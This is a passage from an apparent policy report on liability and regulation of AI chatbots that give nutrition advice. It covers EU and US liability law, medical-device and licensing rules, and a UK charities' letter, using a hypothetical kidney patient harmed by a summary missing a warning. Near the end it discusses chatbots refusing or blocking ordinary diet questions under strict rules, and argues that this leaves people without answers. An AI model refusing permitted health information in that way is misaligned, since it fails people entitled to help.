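The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. Once an injured person has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and it can ask the court to make the claimant disclose evidence too.

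A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence would be hard to use for overgeneralised summaries because Peters and Chin-Yee published their experiment on them in April 2025.

Directives generally take effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. If a country is late, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state. Anyone planning to sue therefore has to check the law of the country concerned. Claims based on fault will also still differ between countries, because the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases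 involving AI.

### The kidney patient's claim

In the earlier example, a man with advanced kidney disease ends up in hospital after an AI summary recommends a potassium-enriched salt without a kidney warning. The table shows four ways he could sue the developer, two in the US and two in the EU. The new EU directive would apply only if the system came onto the market after 9 December 2026.

| Claim | Must he prove carelessness? | Main difficulty |
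|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Yes | Showing that the developer owed him a duty of care |
| US product liability | Not in theory, but claims about design or warnings often come close | Persuading the court that the fault is in a product and not in an idea |
| Negligence under national law in the EU | Usually | Showing what a careful developer would have done |
| The new EU directive | No | Persuading the court that the summary is more than information |

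German law illustrates the third row. Someone who merely gives advice is generally not liable for the consequences, unless the advice amounts to a wrongful act, such as carelessly injuring a person's health. The man could rely on that exception.

Whichever claim he chooses, he first has to prove what the summary said. A screenshot would help a lot, since chatbot conversations can be hard to recover and the wording of Overviews keeps changing. Without one, he could ask the court to order the company to produce its records. The directive's disclosure rules would make a bigger difference in European countries where powers to demand documents are weak than in the US, where both sides already have broad powers to do so.

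Next he has to show that the system was at fault, and one bad answer may not be enough. An expert could ask the same version his question 100 times. If 70 answers left out the kidney warning, that would be good evidence of a defect. If only one did, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Internal tests could matter even more. A developer that knew its system dropped kidney warnings and released it unchanged would have little defence against a negligence claim.

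To establish causation, he must show that the salt raised his potassium and that the summary led him to use the salt. Blood tests from before and after the switch would be the best evidence that the salt raised it, because kidney failure and some drugs can also raise potassium. Statistics can support the claim. In the care-home trial, high readings were about three times as common with the substitute, which implies that about two thirds of the high readings in that group would not have occurred without it ((3 − 1)/3). That exceeds the usual standard of proof in US civil cases, a probability of more than half. But the participants did not have advanced kidney disease, and most of their raised levels did not last.

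For the second part, he has to persuade the court that he would have acted differently if the summary had included the warning. A history of following his doctor's dietary advice would make that believable. If his doctor had already told him to avoid potassium, the developer would argue that one more warning would have changed nothing.

His own carelessness could also reduce the award. If a US jury valued his injury at $100,000 and put 40% of the fault on him, he would receive $60,000 in most states. In many states he would get nothing if he were more than half at fault, and in a few he would get nothing if he were at fault at all. The EU directive also allows courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault.

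He might do better to sue the company that made the salt. Salt is plainly a product, so if the label had no warning for people with kidney disease, he would not have to argue about whether information can be defective. If the label did have a warning, the salt company would have a good defence, and the AI developer would cite the same label. A claim against the journal that published the trial would be weak, because the print cases protect publishers and the journal's readers were mostly doctors.

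### What terms of use can and cannot exclude

AI companies commonly tell people in their terms of use not to rely on the output for medical decisions, and limit what the company will pay if something goes wrong. In the US, these terms can force a user to take a dispute to private arbitration instead of court, and many states enforce agreements not to sue over ordinary carelessness. Courts are much less willing to enforce those that cover gross negligence or deliberate harm, or to let a manufacturer disclaim liability when a defective product injures a consumer. The company must also show that the user agreed to the terms, which is difficult if the kidney patient just typed a question into Google and read what appeared.

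Warnings can help a company even when they are not part of a contract. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes. But the journalist who received the answer soon found that it was false, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. A patient who believed an answer and was injured would have a stronger case than Walters did.

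Under the new EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Older consumer rules also make it hard to enforce terms that exclude liability for negligently injuring a consumer. A court may consider a company's description of what its product is for when deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect, but it must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that health questions are unforeseeable, because it has counted how many people ask them.

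## Rules and oversight before harm occurs

A court can compensate a reader only after an injury, and only if the reader can prove what was in the summary. Regulators could act earlier, for example by requiring tests before release, or warnings for particular groups. But most of their powers depend on what a company claims or sells, so those powers usually don't cover general answers about nutrition.

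The table shows how the main rules apply to a free chatbot that summarises the salt substitute trial without mentioning that the trial excluded people with serious kidney disease.

| Rules | Who must comply | Trigger | Possible penalty | Is the summary covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US, EU, UK) | The manufacturer | An intended medical purpose | US: seizure, injunction, fines; UK: fines or up to six months in prison; EU: each country decides | Usually not |
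| Dietitian licensing (US states) | People who practise dietetics | Individual nutrition advice or use of the title, depending on the state | Fines, orders to stop, sometimes prosecution | Probably not |
| California's AB 489 | Developers and deployers | Implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice | Action by licensing boards, including injunctions | Only if it implies this |
| US advertising law | Companies that market products | A deceptive or unsupported claim | Orders, and fines for breaking them | Not unless it promotes a product |
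| EU food claims | Businesses that market food | A health claim in commercial communication | Each country decides | Not unless it promotes a food |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Developers and deployers | A system that talks to people or generates text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, but only the use of AI has to be disclosed |

### Medical devices and their intended purpose

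In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency distinguishes the two.

Under this policy, a company can claim that its product encourages healthy eating or helps people lose weight. It can also mention a disease if experts generally accept that lifestyle matters for it, but only in cautious terms, such as "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes. The FDA gives the example of an app that tracks calories and helps people manage a healthy eating plan, which may help them live well with high blood pressure. The policy does not cover an app whose maker claims it treats obesity or anorexia.

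The product must also be low risk. The FDA's examples of riskier products are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers, implants and devices that take blood. None involves bad advice, although a wrong answer about potassium could kill someone with kidney failure. The FDA points out that inclusion in the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. The guidance is not binding and doesn't mention chatbots, so there is some doubt about how the agency would treat them.

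Boubker notes in *Digital health policy* that the FDA updated its guidance on clinical decision support software on the same day. That guidance is of little use to developers of public chatbots, because the legal exemption it explains is for software that advises health professionals, not patients.

Under EU law, whether software is a medical device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. The introduction to the EU's medical device regulation excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being. The definition in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), likewise depends on an intended medical purpose. *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a post on the MHRA's MedRegs blog, applies this to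 LLMs. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model is likely to be one if its developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims that people can use it for them.

A modest product description may not be enough to avoid the UK rules. The NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* warns developers that the MHRA interprets intended purpose as broadly as possible. The agency has also issued guidance on AI tools that turn medical consultations into notes. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse and does not consider a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" adequate protection.

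Regulating products by their intended purpose is reasonable because a company can test for the uses it offers but not for everything people might do with a product. A kitchen scale should not become a medical device because someone with diabetes weighs bread on it. But this approach suits LLMs badly, because the same chatbot can give one user a recipe and the next user advice about failing kidneys. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, based on an MHRA workshop, acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine an LLM's output. The Medical Republic's *Who’s accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?* complains that companies present their assistants as general wellness tools while people use them for diagnosis and treatment.

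ChatGPT Health is a borderline case. OpenAI says it supports medical care rather than replacing it, but the product can draw on users' medical records and is meant to advise them how urgently to see a clinician. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites an independent evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergency scenarios. A regulator could reasonably decide that such a product has a medical purpose, however OpenAI describes it. That decision would not cover an ordinary chatbot's summary of a diet trial.

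### Licences for people who give diet advice

Some US states allow only licensed people to give individual nutrition advice, while others, including California, mainly restrict who may use the title of dietitian. The UK also protects the title but lets anyone give advice on diet.

In the US, the constitutional protection of free speech may limit dietetics licensing laws. Steve Cooksey, a North Carolina blogger with type 2 diabetes, promoted a low-carbohydrate diet and answered readers' questions. In 2012 the state's dietetics board reviewed his website and told him he needed a licence for some of the personal advice he gave. A federal appeals court ruled in *Cooksey v. Futrell* (2013) that he could sue, because the board's actions had led him to censor himself. The board later relaxed its guidance, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the licensing law was constitutional.

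Heather Kokesch Del Castillo lost a similar case in Florida. She sold health coaching that included tailored diet advice, and the state charged her about $750 in fines and costs for working without a licence. In *Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), another federal appeals court upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated professional conduct and restricted speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court has since considered when a professional's words count as protected speech in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about talk therapy, so courts may decide cases like Del Castillo's differently in future.

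Florida had by then changed its law to let unlicensed people give nutrition advice, except to clients under a doctor's care for a condition that requires nutritional treatment. That is a sensible limit, and it could work for AI too. A summary of the salt trial for any reader resembles a blog post or a diet book, while a meal plan for someone who has told the chatbot about her kidney disease is much closer to the service Florida still restricts.

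However, legislators wrote these laws for human practitioners, and a board would have to argue that a company practises dietetics through its software. The company could then raise the same free-speech defence as Cooksey and Del Castillo. Making chatbots pass the dietitians' exam would not help much either, because they score well on knowledge tests but can still give poor advice.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, deals with a narrower problem. It bars developers and deployers from using words or phrases, in advertisements or in the chatbot itself, that falsely suggest a licensed human professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Anna, your kidney specialist" would probably break this law, but leaving out the kidney warning would not break it if the chatbot didn't pose as a professional. California has no licensing board for dietitians, so it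 is less clear who would enforce the law against a chatbot that posed as one.

### Health claims in advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for the health claims they use to sell products. In 2022 guidance, the FTC said this generally means randomised trials in humans, with participants who resemble the advertisement's audience. A company that used the Chinese trial to sell potassium salt to healthy 30-year-olds could therefore break this requirement by ignoring whom the trial studied. A chatbot that makes the same mistake is usually not advertising a product, so the requirement doesn't apply.

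The standard does apply to what a developer claims about its chatbot. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that advertised its chatbot as equal to a dietitian would also need evidence. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid. It could try to use this power against a developer that took no action despite knowing its system left out kidney warnings, but it would need evidence that people were being harmed or were likely to be.

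The EU's regulation on nutrition and health claims (1924/2006) is stricter about wording. Businesses may use only authorised health claims in labels, advertising and other commercial communication about food. For example, a salt company whose product contains enough potassium may use the authorised claim that potassium "contributes to the maintenance of normal blood pressure", but it may not claim that its salt prevents strokes. A chatbot can make that claim because the regulation does not cover non-commercial communication, such as the press and scientific publications.

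The exception is reasonable, since journalists and scientists need to be able to report trial results. It also means the answer's legal status depends on who offers the chatbot. If a supermarket's chatbot told customers that the shop's own potassium salt prevents strokes, the supermarket would probably be making an unauthorised health claim.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose

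Article 50 of the EU AI Act clearly covers chatbots that summarise diet studies, but it requires little of their developers. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design these chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. For systems already on the market in August, they had until 2 December 2026 to add this mark.

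Deployers that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that an AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A magazine could publish an AI summary of the salt trial without a label if an editor had checked it and the magazine took editorial responsibility. The exception makes sense because readers have someone to hold responsible. But an editor who compares the summary only with the trial's abstract will not notice that the summary omits the kidney exclusion.

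None of these duties covers the accuracy of the summary. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI and then tells a man with kidney failure to switch to potassium salt complies with Article 50. In the German experiment on nutrition texts, most people did not notice such a label. The AI Act has much stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, but these generally do not apply to a chatbot without a medical purpose.

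The EU's Digital Services Act may be more useful against bad AI Overviews. It requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to public health. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, without waiting for an injured reader to sue. In 2024, the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were managing the risks of generative AI in their search engines, including false answers. The Act addresses risks across a whole service, so it is better suited to a pattern of missing caveats than to one bad answer about salt.

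### The letter from 115 UK health organisations

Health charities in Britain want rules about the content of AI answers. On 2 November 2026 the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for people who produce health information, published an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The 115 signatories include Cancer Research UK, Macmillan Cancer Support and the British Heart Foundation. They ask the government to bring together AI companies, regulators, the health system and patient organisations to agree minimum safety standards, and to set up a framework for monitoring how AI-generated information affects patients and health inequalities.

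The letter also asks for a system to verify trusted UK sources, which AI systems would have to prioritise and cite. It calls for mandatory warnings, guidance on high-risk topics, and directions to health services and support organisations.

Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, complains that AI answers do not always make clear where information came from and may give advice from other countries that is wrong for British patients. For example, the new US guidelines recommend 84 to 112 g of protein a day for a 70 kg person, while the British reference intake is about 53 g. A British reader who got the American figure without its source could double her protein intake without knowing that Britain recommends much less.

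The campaign's evidence shows widespread concern but gives little indication of how often AI summaries cause harm. According to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, almost half of the forum's members have seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. Nearly one in ten members surveyed had evidence that misinformation in Overviews had affected users. Liver UK also cites a finding that more than a third of people aged 18 to 24 know someone who suffered serious harm after a health decision based on false or misleading information. That figure is not limited to AI, and several respondents may know the same person.

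The charities also have interests of their own. More than six in ten organisations that responded to the survey reported fewer visits to their websites since AI Overviews launched, and one in ten said this was affecting their income. PIF runs the PIF TICK, the quality mark the letter proposes to build on. These interests are a reason to have somebody else choose the verified sources, but they don't make the safety concerns wrong.

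The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter by early December. On 6 October it had already accepted a different set of proposals, all 44 recommendations from an independent commission on AI in healthcare (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones. New AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers. Devices would be monitored continuously, and the public could look up safety problems with a particular device.

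All of this would be useful for chatbots that give diet advice, but the announcement is about medical devices and NHS care and does not mention chatbots for the general public. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission also considered wider issues such as accountability and transparency, so the government could build on its work. For now, agreeing to the 44 recommendations does not mean agreeing to the charities' requests.

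Two senior government advisers, McLean and Whitty, have come closer to the letter's position. In *Meeting the challenge of health misinformation together*, they argue that public health tools need rigorous evaluation and should state how certain they are, ideally in numbers. Numbers would make the tools easier to check. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% certainty, about 90 should be right. For nutrition, though, a chatbot would need to distinguish its confidence in an answer from the strength of the evidence. It might be 95% sure that the evidence on salt substitutes is low-certainty, and a reader who saw only "95%" could mistake that evidence for strong.

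### What standards would cost

The cost of standards depends on how regulators write them. PIF has previously gone further than the letter. The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* reports that PIF asked the MHRA to apply medical device rules to models that give health advice. Regulators would then have strong powers, but developers change their models often and might have to reassess them each time. Some developers would probably block health questions instead.

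A required test on a list of high-risk topics would be much cheaper. By the estimate in the section on audits, reviewing a 60-question test takes about 75 hours of dietitians' time. Reviewing twenty such tests for every major new version of a chatbot would take 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one dietitian. A company like Google could easily afford that, but a small charity could not. Developers should therefore bear most of the duty to test, and the duty should increase with the number of users. Deployers should test the questions their own users are likely to ask.

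Some monitoring needs no new law. A university or public body could put the same few hundred diet questions to the main chatbots every month and publish the results. This would show whether answers were getting better or worse, but finding out whether anyone was harmed would require a system for reporting incidents.

### When the official source is disputed or out of date

The letter's request for verified sources seems to be its weakest part for nutrition, at least if companies treated those sources as the final word. British guidance can be stricter than the World Health Organization's, as the potassium salt example shows. A chatbot that used only British sources would never tell a healthy 70-year-old with high blood pressure that other experts think the salt could help her.

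Official advice can also be slow to change. An outdated verified leaflet might still tell patients with confusion caused by liver disease to restrict protein, and an AI system would repeat that advice with official backing. The verification scheme would need review dates and a quick way to withdraw a page when the evidence changes.

Despite these problems, an NHS page is a much better starting point than a supplement seller's blog, and a British reader needs to know the national advice. A better rule would require AI systems to give the relevant national advice, with its date, and to mention any serious disagreement with it. Summaries could still be inaccurate, since an AI system can misreport a good source.

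### People without a dietitian

Strict rules could also hurt people who have no one else to ask. Many people cannot afford a dietitian or would wait months for an appointment. Sophie Randall, PIF's director, acknowledges that AI can give quick, accessible answers to people who struggle to reach the health service. In the Health Foundation's *From chatbots to clinics* (2026), a doctor likewise discusses how AI is opening up health information to patients.

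In the US, this argument has political support. In *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients*, Pearl (2026) wants the federal government to help more patients use AI. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as saying that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The FDA is part of his department, so it seems unlikely to tighten its rules on wellness chatbots soon. However, Kennedy was talking about reviewing a patient's full medical record, which a chatbot summarising a diet trial usually doesn't have.

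The objection is strong against rules that would make chatbots refuse to discuss diet, since some people would turn instead to patient forums, where they might get worse answers. It is much weaker against rules about what an answer must contain. A person without a dietitian loses nothing if a chatbot adds that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor before using potassium salt, and she needs that warning more than someone whose dietitian would catch the mistake.

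The letter's request for guidance on high-risk topics therefore looks more promising than its request for general warnings, which many readers ignore. Dangerous answers may be concentrated in a few subjects, as they were in the audit of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets. Dietitians could list what a safe answer to each high-risk question must include, such as the need for vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified foods. They would miss some dangers at first, since nobody would have thought to list sodium bromide, and would have to add them as new cases appeared.
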